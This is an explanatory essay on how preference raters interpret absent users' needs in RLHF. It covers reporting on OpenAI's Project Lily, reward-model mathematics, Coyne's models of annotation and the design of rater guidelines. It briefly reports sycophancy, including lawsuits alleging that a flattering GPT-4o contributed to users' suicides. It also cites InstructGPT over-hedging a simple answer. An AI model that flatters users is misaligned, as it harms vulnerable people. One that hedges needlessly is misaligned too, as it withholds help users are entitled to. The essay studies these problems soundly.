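# Preference raters and data annotators as interpreters of AI users' needs

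## What preference raters do and how their choices train a model

AI developers pay preference raters, whom researchers also call annotators or labelers, to read the requests that users send to an AI model and judge which of several answers is better. Developers use these judgements to train the model towards the answers that raters favoured, and to measure whether a new version improves on the old one. The user who sent the request normally takes no part, so the rater has to work out what the user wanted before deciding which answer serves them best. Raters do this under the developer's written instructions on what counts as better, called rater guidelines.

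### Project Lily

A leak in September 2026 revealed details of one such programme. Using internal documents and real conversations, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read what people type into ChatGPT, sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. OpenAI calls the work Project Lily internally, and the raters' title is "prompt reviewer".

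According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a rater first reads a conversation from which OpenAI has tried to remove personal details. The rater then summarises what the user was trying to accomplish, before criticising several versions of ChatGPT's answer and scoring each from one to seven. The scores depend on the summary, which is the rater's interpretation of the user.

Raters' choices also rest on targets that OpenAI set beforehand, which include less sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and a more restrained, professional tone. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that raters check whether the reply answers the question and mark it down if ChatGPT claims to have a human life. They accept "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like". Some lonely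 users might find the second sentence comforting. A rater who suspects this still has to mark it down, because OpenAI has already decided what is good for everyone on this point. OpenAI has a motive to decide this centrally, because several lawsuits allege that its earlier and very flattering GPT-4o model contributed to users' suicides.

Raters get no username, but above the request they see a "user memories summary", an overview of the user's past dealings with ChatGPT. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that the summary can reveal earlier uses of the chatbot and, in some cases, the user's likely location. It gives raters context, meaning information about the user and the situation that the request itself does not state. OpenAI runs the material through a model called Privacy Filter before raters see it, and acknowledges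 that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and can remove too little when it has little text to go on. A better filter would remove some details that help raters, because a rare illness or a small home town can identify a person and also show a rater what that person needs.

One rater told 404 Media that the job pays more than $50 an hour and is largely repetitive, and that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict one another. This single account doesn't include the guidelines, so outsiders can't tell how serious the contradictions are. If the rater is right, two raters' scores may differ partly because they followed different versions of the guidelines.

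404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication, but afterward pointed to a notice on its site that humans may review content to improve model performance. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old and that OpenAI had since rewritten its help page on opting out without mentioning human readers. Constantin argues that OpenAI had a duty to inform users when it collected their conversations, and cites a September 2025 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice. The Insider's *Реклама в ChatGPT подбирается по личным данным пользователей* reports that in October 404 Media tested ChatGPT's advertising system by placing two advertisements stating that OpenAI hires people to read chats.

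Telling users that raters may read their conversations matters for interpretation as well as privacy. In some of the leaked conversations, users asked ChatGPT to keep what they said secret. People who think they are writing to a machine that remembers them have little reason to explain their circumstances for a rater who doesn't know them.

Users' settings also determine whose requests reach raters. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI makes conversations eligible for review by default on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, but not on Enterprise, Business and Education accounts. Opting out does not withdraw earlier conversations. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also uses human review, but only for users who have turned the setting on. The two companies' raters therefore read requests from users selected in different ways, and neither group sees a representative sample of everyone who uses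 the product.

Much about Project Lily remains unknown. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, the leaked material does not name the model that OpenAI is improving. Neither IBTimes Australia nor Tom's Hardware reports how many raters judge the same conversation, how often they agree, or what happens to the summaries of users' intentions. The purpose of the scores is also unclear. Cox writes of contractors training ChatGPT, while Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) calls the reviews part of an evaluation process. Scores used to train a model affect users much more directly than scores that only measure it. It is also uncertain how many of the judgements are human, since Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026)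 reports that several contractors lost their jobs for using AI tools.

### How comparisons train a model

The established way to train a model on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whether or not OpenAI uses these particular scores that way. Developers turned to it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. It is also far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. So developers collect raters' choices and let a model infer the formula from them.

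Suppose a user asks, "Is coffee good for you?", a question from an experiment on giving raters more context. Answer A lists coffee's general benefits, while Answer B first warns people with high blood pressure. RLHF uses these two answers to change the assistant in four steps.

The process begins with comparisons, in which a rater records which of two answers to a request is better. Raters can often also record how much better it is. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so the rater must choose a side. Anthropic, like some other developers, then reduced each rating to A or B before training the reward model. The record would be the same whether a rater chose B because they thought it slightly better or because they thought A irresponsible.

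Separate scores, like those in Project Lily, can also be turned into comparisons. One simple method pairs the highest-scored answer to a request with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. Scores of seven and one then produce the same comparison as scores of six and five. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer shown may be wrong. If the person asking about coffee wants to know about drinking it while pregnant, the comparison will still have a winner even though neither A nor B helps her much.

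The second step is aggregation, in which the developer combines the judgements of different raters. Suppose ten raters compare the coffee answers, and six choose A and four choose B. The developer can take a majority vote and record only that A is better, or keep all ten judgements, which preserves the disagreement. If each comparison has only one rater, aggregation happens in the next step, when the developer fits one model to all the raters' choices.

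That next step is to train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. Most developers link scores to choices through a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance of choosing A is one half. The further A's score rises above B's, the closer that chance comes to one. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, adding five points to both doesn't change it, and a single score can't be interpreted on its own.

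Training starts with arbitrary scores. For each comparison, the training procedure computes the probability that the current scores assign to the rater's choice, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. For the coffee answers, each vote for A raises A's score relative to B's by an amount proportional to 1 − σ, where σ is the probability that the current scores assign to a rater choosing A. Each vote for B lowers it by an amount proportional to σ. With six votes for A and four for B, these adjustments cancel when 6(1 − σ) = 4σ, or σ = 0.6. The reward gap that produces this probability is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 in favour of A.

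Two different situations could produce that number. All ten raters may have found the answers nearly equal, and six happened to lean towards A. Or six may have pictured a healthy user and four a user with high blood pressure, with each rater sure of the choice. The reward gap is the same in both cases. The basic reward model also receives only a request and an answer, with no information about who is asking unless the developer adds it to the request. Without that information, the model cannot score A higher for one user and B higher for another when both have typed the same five words.

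The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant answers a large number of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the model they started with, since an assistant trained hard to raise its score can drift into odd answers that the reward model overrates. Raters take no part in this stage, but the reward model extends their choices to requests that none of them read. If the penalty is weak, the assistant may come to give the answer with the slightly higher score almost every time, so an answer about coffee that six raters out of ten preferred can become the one nearly all users get.

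Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on the comparisons themselves, using the same Bradley–Terry formula.

### Who the raters are and why the user is absent

Developers use roughly three kinds of raters. Crowdworkers pick up small tasks on online marketplaces and are usually paid per task. Contractors work for longer stretches through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters for the developer. Credentialed experts such as doctors, lawyers or programmers judge answers that a layperson could not check. The Project Lily raters are contractors. Crossing Hurdles helps to recruit them, and Mercor, an AI-training company, processes their pay. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets behind the most popular language models.

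Expertise helps raters judge an answer, but it doesn't give them more information about the user. A cardiologist can tell whether the warning in answer B is correct and how much it matters to a patient with high blood pressure, but knows no more than a crowdworker about whether this user has the condition.

Although the user is the obvious person to ask, developers mostly do not, and timing is one of several reasons. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, so each new version requires new answers and judgements. By the time a developer has generated several candidate answers to an old request, the user has left the conversation. If the developer has also removed the user's identity, the rater cannot go back and ask them.

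Another is the need for many comparisons on a schedule. Lambert sketches a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions beforehand, expect to throw away more of the early batches than the later ones, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. For work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to book raters weeks ahead. A company can have paid staff keep to a schedule and follow long instructions, but it can't realistically ask that of its customers.

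Developers also have a reason to distrust users' judgments of answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their choices could make a model sycophantic. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question of whether the person who writes a request should also judge the answers. But using a separate judge makes long conversations impractical to collect, because somebody has to read each reply and respond to it in real time.

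Users also provide some preferences themselves. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers and asked them to pick one, many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and visitors to the public site Arena compare models on their own requests. Some companies train on these signals, and others use them only to measure how models compare. The signals are weak evidence, partly because a click doesn't record the user's reason. Lambert also reproduces a pair of answers that ChatGPT once offered him and notes that they were very close in content, which makes a choice between them noisy.

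### Need, want and preference

Needs, wants and preferences are easily confused. A need is what the user requires an answer to do for them, whether or not they said so. A want is what they are consciously seeking, which their request may express well or badly. OpenAI's (2025) specification of how its models should behave gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, which fits the words of the request but isn't what the user wanted. A preference is narrower than either, because it is only which of two answers someone would choose. A coffee drinker with high blood pressure may want to hear that the habit is harmless, may prefer answer A for that reason, and may still need the warning in answer B. RLHF records preferences, usually the rater's. A comparison gives information about the user's need only if the rater guessed that need correctly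 and chose by it rather than by personal taste.

The coffee request tells a rater very little about the user, who might be a healthy student who wants a quick reply without the warning, or someone taking tablets for high blood pressure, who could be misled by a list of benefits. "You" might mean the person typing or people in general. In Project Lily, a rater who saw in the memories summary that the user had recently asked about blood-pressure tablets would have good reason to choose B. Without that information, a rater has to imagine a typical user or imagine being the user, and two careful raters who imagine different people will choose different answers.

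## Deciding whose judgement the rater should give

Raters can disagree about the coffee answers because they picture different users, but also because they understand the job differently. One may try to choose the answer OpenAI would choose, another the medically sounder answer, and another the answer she would like to receive herself. A developer that doesn't tell raters which of these it wants will probably collect a mixture, and the comparisons won't show which standard each rater used.

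In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues that a rater's judgement can count as an extension of the developer's own judgement, as evidence, or as an exercise of authority, and that each role calls for a differently designed rating programme.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, raters stand in for the developer's staff, who have no time to judge every answer. A rater should choose what the staff would have chosen. Company researchers can overrule ratings they disagree with, since the aim is to reproduce the company's view. The developer should therefore select people who tend to agree with its staff, and ask them questions such as "Which best fits company policy?" It can compare their ratings with gold labels, which are its researchers' judgements on test items, and remove raters who diverge too far. When raters disagree,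 it can usually record only the winning answer and treat the dissent as noise.

A rater supplies evidence when her judgement gives the developer a reason to change its mind. When the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the developer needs raters who know the subject. It can ask them, "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Knowledgeable people should give the same answer, so agreement between raters is a sensible check and a majority verdict is defensible.

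A developer may also want evidence of what a community believes or prefers, such as whether its members find a joke offensive. The developer can look for people who are good at detecting other people's views, or recruit a cross-section of the community and let them answer for themselves. It shouldn't require raters to agree, since a divided community should produce divided ratings. It should also keep the percentages, because if 40% of people find the joke offensive, recording only the majority's "not offensive" loses most of what the developer wanted to learn.

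When raters have authority, their choices bind the developer because of who the raters are, whether or not the choices are correct. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". A lone rater lacks this authority, but a group can acquire it if the developer selects its members at random or to represent the population, and agrees to follow their decisions. The developer can ask raters about the decision directly, with a question such as "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" Gold labels make no sense here, because the group isn't mistaken when it disagrees with the developer. How to combine the votes is a question of fairness, and majority rule is the usual starting point.

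Coyne argues that raters can have authority over a company even though it writes their questions and can dismiss them, because governments create independent agencies and then let them decide without interference. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but it depends on the developer really giving up its power to overrule the raters, and Coyne concedes that developers seldom explicitly agree to this.

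Some of these roles can coexist. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to reach the truth and partly because jurors are ordinary citizens picked at random, so evidence and authority can support each other. Extension is incompatible with authority, because a developer that removes raters for disagreeing with it destroys their independence. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too. The exception, which matters for users' needs, is when a developer wants raters to track something outside the company, such as the truth or the community's standards. It should then choose raters who can do that well, even if they have little in common with its staff.

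### InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant

Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) say they are aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They wrote the raters' instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and, when hiring raters, considered how well candidates agreed with their own judgements.

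The researchers' preferences are only one item on a longer list, though. The model also reflects the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. It also reflects the customers whose requests OpenAI used for training, many of whom came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI's own employees. Customers' interests can differ from their users' interests, since a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues say they do not claim that researchers, raters or customers are "the right source of preferences".

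They also asked raters to do their best to infer what the person who wrote each request intended, and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. This is closer to asking for evidence about the user than to asking what OpenAI would like. It fits Coyne's exception, because the researchers wanted a model that did what its users intended. But then agreement with the researchers is a poor qualification for a rater, because the researchers had not met the users either. The researchers acknowledged that a user's intention could differ from what a rater inferred from the request alone, and that raters could not see the setting in which an answer would appear.

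Early in the project, the researchers asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful. They dropped this question because, without the missing context, it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the answer. They asked instead whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, whether it denigrated a protected group, and whether it contained sexual or violent content. A rater can judge these things by reading the answer, but those judgements don't establish whether the answer would hurt the person who asked for it.

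Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 assistant under evidence. He quotes its researchers, who let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They did not filter workers by agreement, chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. I think the classification is less certain than he suggests, because the researchers' goal, according to the same passage, was to test their training techniques.

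Researchers with that aim could leave a word undefined without believing that the crowd was well informed about it. Letting workers interpret "helpful" also didn't settle whether they should judge on their own behalf, the public's or a particular user's.

### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

Coyne describes three ways a programme can fail when its designers confuse these roles. One is self-defeat, in which parts of the programme work against each other. OpenAI tested applicants for agreement with its researchers, but also asked them how well they could recognise speech that was sensitive for different groups. That ability matters most when raters know something the researchers don't, and testing for agreement can screen those raters out. Anthropic wanted its workers' own judgements, but ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, where the researchers' opinions could influence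 them. Coyne considers both cases minor and accepts that Anthropic may have needed the channel to run the work.

Vague instructions cause fragmentation. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater could take "harmless" to mean harmless according to company policy, another according to her own conscience and a third according to her community's standards, and the developer would then train one reward model on all three readings. Coyne suggests these different readings partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment that separates it from simpler explanations, such as answers of similar quality or tired raters, and he calls for research on how instructions change raters' approach.

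Misattribution means misdescribing the programme to the public. Suppose a company announces that independent experts decided what its model should tell patients, when its staff chose experts who agreed with them and overruled the rest. If the model then harms someone, the experts appear to share the blame for decisions the company controlled. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". Even the phrase "human preferences" can mislead in this way. Ouyang and colleagues point out that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of particular people doing a paid job under a particular employer's instructions.

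### Helpfulness and the single absent user

Coyne proposes splitting the rating work into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. The developer's judgement can govern tone, knowledgeable raters can check a medication dose, a cross-section of the community can judge offensiveness, and a representative group can decide whether the model should take sides in a political controversy. He notes that helpfulness itself breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

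None of these parts covers what the user was asking for. Coyne doesn't discuss that question, so the answer here is an inference from his scheme. The rater's judgement of what the user meant is closest to evidence about a fact, because the person who typed "Is coffee good for you?" usually had something in mind, and neither company policy nor a public vote can change what it was.

But the advice that goes with factual evidence works badly in this case. The developer is supposed to choose raters with relevant knowledge, but nobody in the pool knows this user. Gold labels don't help much, because the researchers who write them are guessing from the same five words. Agreement among raters is also weak evidence. If eleven raters each have a 60% chance of guessing the user's meaning correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. But if all eleven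 wrongly assume that the user is healthy because the request mentions no illness, they will make the same mistake, and asking eleven people is no better than asking one.

To evaluate InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues recruited a separate group of raters who had produced none of the training data. Like the original raters, they strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from. This is good evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned the original raters' tastes, but much weaker evidence that its responses matched what users wanted, because the new raters were also judging responses to other people's requests.

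Evidence about a community can give the rater a starting estimate of what people who type these words usually mean, but it can't show whether this user is an exception. A representative panel has no special authority either, because it represents the public and the request belongs to one person, so if anyone's answer should count because of who they are, it is the user's.

So Coyne's category of evidence can include this case, but the developer would need different methods. It would have to give raters context about the user, let them record that they can't tell what the request was for, and check their readings against the judgements of the people who made the requests. When raters understand a request differently, the developer should keep each reading, because a majority vote between answers hides them.

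### The coffee answers under four instructions

The coffee example shows how much depends on the question raters receive. Answer A lists the benefits, and answer B includes the blood-pressure warning. The circumstances below are hypothetical.

Suppose first that the rater is told to choose the answer that best fits company policy, which is to keep replies short and avoid warnings nobody requested. The rater should choose A, even if they think the policy is unwise. If a lawsuit then leads the company to require warnings in health answers, the rater should choose B, although neither the user nor the medical evidence has changed.

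Raters asked to choose the medically more accurate answer may find a tie, because A's list of benefits and B's warning can both be true. A doctor might prefer B for being more complete, but that is a different standard from accuracy, and a form that forces a choice would not show that the standard had changed.

Raters instructed to choose what most people would want should choose A if nine out of ten people who ask are healthy and would like a quick reply. This applies even to raters who personally like warnings.

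Finally, the developer might ask the rater what this user needs. A rater who knows about the blood-pressure tablets should choose B. A rater who doesn't know has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the user has high blood pressure, L the harm of leaving out a warning she needs, and c the nuisance of including a warning she doesn't need. The expected loss is pL for A and (1 − p)c for B, so B is the better guess whenever pL > (1 − p)c.

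If p is one in ten and L is 20 times c, A's expected loss is 2c and B's is 0.9c. The rater should choose B, although nine users in ten would have preferred A. If L is only five times c, A's expected loss falls to 0.5c and B's stays at 0.9c, so A is better. Surveys and medical research could improve the estimate of p. Comparing L with c also involves a value judgement about how much annoyance to many people is worth accepting to protect a few, and medical training alone doesn't qualify anyone to make that judgement for everyone else.

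### Who interprets the need

The philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in "Talking about Needs" (*Ethics*, 1989) that deciding what people need is a political act. She was writing about the welfare state, in which officials, experts and social movements compete to define what citizens need. She revised the article as "Struggle over Needs" for her book *Unruly Practices* (1989).

In the version reprinted in *Fortunes of Feminism*, Fraser observes that claims about needs have the form "A needs X in order to Y". Few people dispute a general claim, such as that homeless people need shelter in order to live. Disagreement starts with the details, because shelter could mean a bed for the night, a permanent flat, or a flat together with a job and childcare. Each answer depends on assumptions about what the help is for. Fraser therefore distinguishes separate struggles over whether a need deserves public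 attention, how to define it, and whether to meet it. The power to define a need matters because the definition determines what would satisfy it.

One of her examples concerns refuges for women whose husbands beat them. The feminist activists who founded the refuges, many of whom had suffered violence themselves, held that the women needed jobs, day care and affordable housing to be independent. When local governments began to fund the refuges, professional social workers increasingly replaced the activists. The social workers tended to treat the women as clients with psychological problems such as low self-esteem. The official account of the women's needs changed because different people were interpreting them.

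Raters fill in Fraser's formula whenever they judge an answer. In Project Lily, the rater supplies the "in order to" by summarising what the user was trying to accomplish. The coffee drinker may need a warning in order to protect her health, or a short answer in order to decide whether to have another cup. The developer restricts the choice further by setting targets. OpenAI, for example, has raters mark down a chatbot that claims to know what loneliness is like. The user contributes the request and perhaps some earlier conversations, but has no say in the summary or the targets.

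The comparison with welfare has limits. Someone who dislikes an answer about coffee can rephrase the question or use another chatbot, which is much easier than finding another welfare office. But a welfare client at least knows that an official is assessing her case. A ChatGPT user may not know that a rater exists, and the rater's choice can affect the answers many other people receive.

In *The Struggle over Needs* (1989), Fraser argues that some interpretations of needs are better than others. She proposes judging them by how democratic and equal the process behind them was, and by whether their consequences disadvantage some groups. She rejects the idea that the best interpretation is the one that matches the need as it really is. This conflicts with treating a rater as a witness to the facts about a user's need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*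 also reports scepticism about whether needs are objective. But a developer can accept part of Fraser's argument and still rely on evidence, because a rater can be wrong about facts such as whether the user takes blood-pressure tablets. Fraser's tests have more bearing on whether protecting the user's health matters more than giving her the short answer she wanted.

Written principles don't remove the need for interpretation. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the study of how people interpret texts, to describe each rating as "a miniature hermeneutic event". The rater interprets the request, works out which principles apply, decides which takes priority if they conflict, and only then picks an answer. Interpretation is also circular, because a reader's idea of the whole shapes her reading of each part, and the parts can change her idea of the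 whole. A rater who assumes the coffee drinker is healthy will read B's warning as clutter. If she then finds a mention of tablets earlier in the conversation, she may change her mind about both the user and the warning.

Razeghi relies on research by Maarten Buyl and colleagues for evidence that this happens often. They found that in a large share of preference data, the developer's stated principles favoured different answers or favoured neither. In these cases the rater has discretion, and the label doesn't show how she used it. Buyl and colleagues also found disagreement where the relevant principles all favoured the same answer. Razeghi concludes that raters "hold the real decision-making power".

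That overstates the power of raters whom a developer can overrule, retrain or dismiss, but they do have power wherever nobody checks their judgements. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so one person's reading of a request could enter the training data without anyone noticing that others would have read it differently. Razeghi recommends recording the reasons for a choice, as judges do in written opinions. This would at least let a reviewer see what the rater had assumed about the user.

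### Ownership, responsibility and paternalism

One of Coyne's two arguments for letting the developer's judgement prevail is that the company owns the model. It has an interest in its reputation, and perhaps in its freedom of speech, so it may decide how the model talks to people. This is persuasive for tone. Coyne also applies the argument to helpfulness, where it is weaker, because a company doesn't learn what a particular user meant by owning the model, and ownership gives it no obvious right to weigh her health against her convenience.

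His other argument is that if raters only extend the developer's judgement, the developer can't blame them when an answer causes harm. Clear instructions also make mistakes easier to trace. InstructGPT hedged too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed unpredictable factors instead of saying that the pumpkin would probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain knowledge. They would have had more trouble finding a cause if each rater had followed their own idea of helpfulness.

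A developer can accept responsibility without making every judgement itself. A hospital is still responsible for its care when it asks patients what treatment they want. A developer could likewise take responsibility for a policy of following users' judgements, including when that policy leads to flattery or harm.

Coyne recognises that extension risks elitism and paternalism, since it lets a few people at a company decide for everyone else. Paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for her own good, is sometimes justified. For example, OpenAI's stricter policy on sycophancy may protect people who would choose a flattering answer that harms them. The justification is weaker when the user faces no serious danger or the developer has only guessed what she wanted. Fraser opposes the paternalism that arises when institutions treat people as having needs but no rights. Applied to AI,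 her position suggests that users should have some right to state their own needs and contest the developer's reading of them, and not just depend on a rater's guess.

Coyne's proposal to split up the ratings would reduce the conflict, because a developer could control tone without deciding what users need. But it would cost more, and the developer would still have to combine the results when, for example, doctors favour the warning and users favour the shorter answer. Coyne acknowledges that his proposal doesn't settle how to weight the ratings, and suggests asking again whether that question calls for extension, evidence or authority. A developer that trains on one combined score has to choose some weighting, whether or not it writes that weighting down.

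## Writing the rater guidelines

After deciding whose judgement it wants, a developer has to turn that decision into instructions that hundreds of raters can follow. It has to choose which criteria to name, which takes priority when two conflict, which examples to give and how much to leave to the raters. Developers have made these choices very differently, and some give raters far more help than others in working out what the user needs.

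### Which criteria to name

OpenAI put most of its advice about the user under helpfulness, one of InstructGPT's three criteria alongside truthfulness and harmlessness. An answer should follow the user's intention, which includes "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Raters had to remember that "the president" might not mean the American one. If a request was too confusing, a good answer would ask what the user meant. But an answer shouldn't invent circumstances, such as by claiming in a drafted email reply that the user is free next weekend.

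For the coffee question, this advice supports both answers. Answer B's warning about high blood pressure may address what the user meant to ask, or it may assume an illness that nobody mentioned. In borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This puts the rater in the user's place, so a rater with high blood pressure could reasonably pick B, while a healthy rater could pick A.

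Anthropic, by contrast, let its crowdworkers define the criteria themselves. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic's researchers hoped a large, varied dataset would give about the same return on investment as a smaller one they had checked more intensively.

DeepMind took the opposite approach with Sparrow, a chatbot it described in 2022. Its researchers broke good conduct down into specific rules, such as not threatening the user and not claiming to be a person, and asked raters about each rule separately. A rater can usually see that a reply contains a threat without knowing who received it. Such rules work well for conduct, but raters can't use them to decide whether the coffee drinker needs a warning.

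PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset from the research group PKU-Alignment, uses a strict test for safety and a loose one for helpfulness. Raters check each answer against 19 categories of harm and count it as safe only if it passes all of them. They rank the answers separately for helpfulness, looking only at quality, clarity and relevance. To judge relevance, they have to decide for themselves what purpose the answer should serve.

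In its guidelines for search raters, Google says much more about users. Raters consider what people might mean by a query and separate the most likely meaning from the less likely ones. They then score each result on a "Needs Met" scale from "Fully Meets" to "Fails to Meet", based largely on how many of those people the result would satisfy. Google therefore defines need across everyone who sends the same query, so a result can score well by serving most of them even if it fails a minority whose need is more serious.

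Other researchers ask people for their own preferences. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people to choose the answers they preferred to everyday chatbot requests. A participant knows her own health and beliefs, which removes one source of error, but she still has to imagine having sent the request. The researchers also published Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 44% of which include a written explanation of the choice. If a rater wrote "I have high blood pressure" to explain choosing answer B, a developer would know that she based the choice on her own circumstances.

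A guideline that tells raters to respect religious users will achieve little if none of the answers they can choose from is religious. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want religious comfort or a secular reply. But when Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers to a request from one model in the usual way, the set included an answer reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking the model to write all four answers together, with diverse values, raised the figure to 60%.

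### Which criterion wins

OpenAI told the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. The researchers explained that these were what they really cared about, but that putting them first in training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when the model should refuse a request, since different uses carry different risks.

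As an exception, the evaluation guidelines let raters choose a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medicine, law or a loan application. If two answers were about equally helpful but had different faults, raters had to judge which was more likely to harm the end user, and record a tie if they couldn't tell.

Suppose a rater thinks the coffee drinker wants a quick reply and would find the warning a nuisance. She should choose A under the training guidelines but probably B under the evaluation guidelines, because the question is about health and leaving out the warning could do harm. Her view of the user is the same in both cases. A developer that reverses its priorities like this will find a poor test result hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to learn from its raters or may have learned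 exactly what they taught it.

Rules about priority also leave room for interpretation. "Much more helpful" and "slightly less harmless" have no fixed meaning, so raters who agree on everything else can still apply them differently.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues proposed names for two ways of handling disagreement among raters. Under prescriptive guidelines, every rater applies one standard and disagreement counts as error, so that the developer can train a model to apply the standard consistently. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views so that researchers can study how people differ. When the group tried both on hate speech, raters with detailed guidelines agreed with one another far more than those who gave their own views. The group advised dataset builders to choose one approach and say which they chose.

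Prescriptive guidelines suit what Coyne calls extension, and descriptive ones suit evidence about a community's views. He points out that a question such as whether an answer is offensive has so little detail that it could fit any of his three roles. In practice, guidelines can combine the two approaches. In its InstructGPT guidelines, OpenAI gave raters definitions, priorities and exceptions, and then told them to use their best judgement.

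Neither approach fits the task of interpreting an absent user's request very well, because the developer can't prescribe what the user meant and isn't trying to find out what the rater likes. The developer could instead prescribe only the procedure, requiring every rater to look through the conversation for signs of the user's purpose and write that purpose down, without telling them what they should find.

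### How examples and wording change ratings

Guidelines usually include examples, and raters can learn more from these than the developer intended. Mihir Parmar and colleagues studied this in *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2023), using datasets that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after reading samples in their instructions. The samples often followed recognisable patterns, which the crowdworkers reproduced. Parmar's group called this instruction bias and found that it could make models look better than they were, because a model could do well by learning the patterns.

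Those crowdworkers were writing questions, whereas preference raters choose between answers, so the effect may differ in size, but it could easily occur with raters too. If every good health answer in the guidelines contains a warning, raters may conclude that answers with warnings are always better, even with written instructions to consider the user. A developer could reduce this risk by using the same pair of answers twice, once for a user who needs the warning and once for a user who doesn't.

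Changing only the question can also change people's choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. One route might have earned more points so far while the other contained better decisions, so a person could sensibly prefer either.

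The researchers kept the scoring fixed and tried to make people judge by a particular standard, such as points earned or quality of decisions. Showing people the relevant calculations or training them brought their choices close to the standard. Rewording the question had a statistically significant effect only for some standards in some settings. In a follow-up, people had to apply a standard they had learned in one game to another game. For one of the standards, their choices didn't conform at all, and the researchers suspected fatigue was the reason.

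This is useful evidence that ratings depend on the question even when people judge by the same goals. It doesn't show how much rewording the question would change ratings of a chatbot, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standards they compare usually coincide when people judge a single answer. But guideline writers face a similar choice. They can ask raters whether an answer was sensible given the information the model had, or whether it would have turned out well for the user. An answer that omits the warning might pass the first test but fail the second.

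Raters' beliefs about what their work is for can also affect their judgements. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgements when they thought a system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. A rater who knows she is training a chatbot may choose a response with a warning because she thinks chatbots in general should give warnings, rather than because this user needs one.

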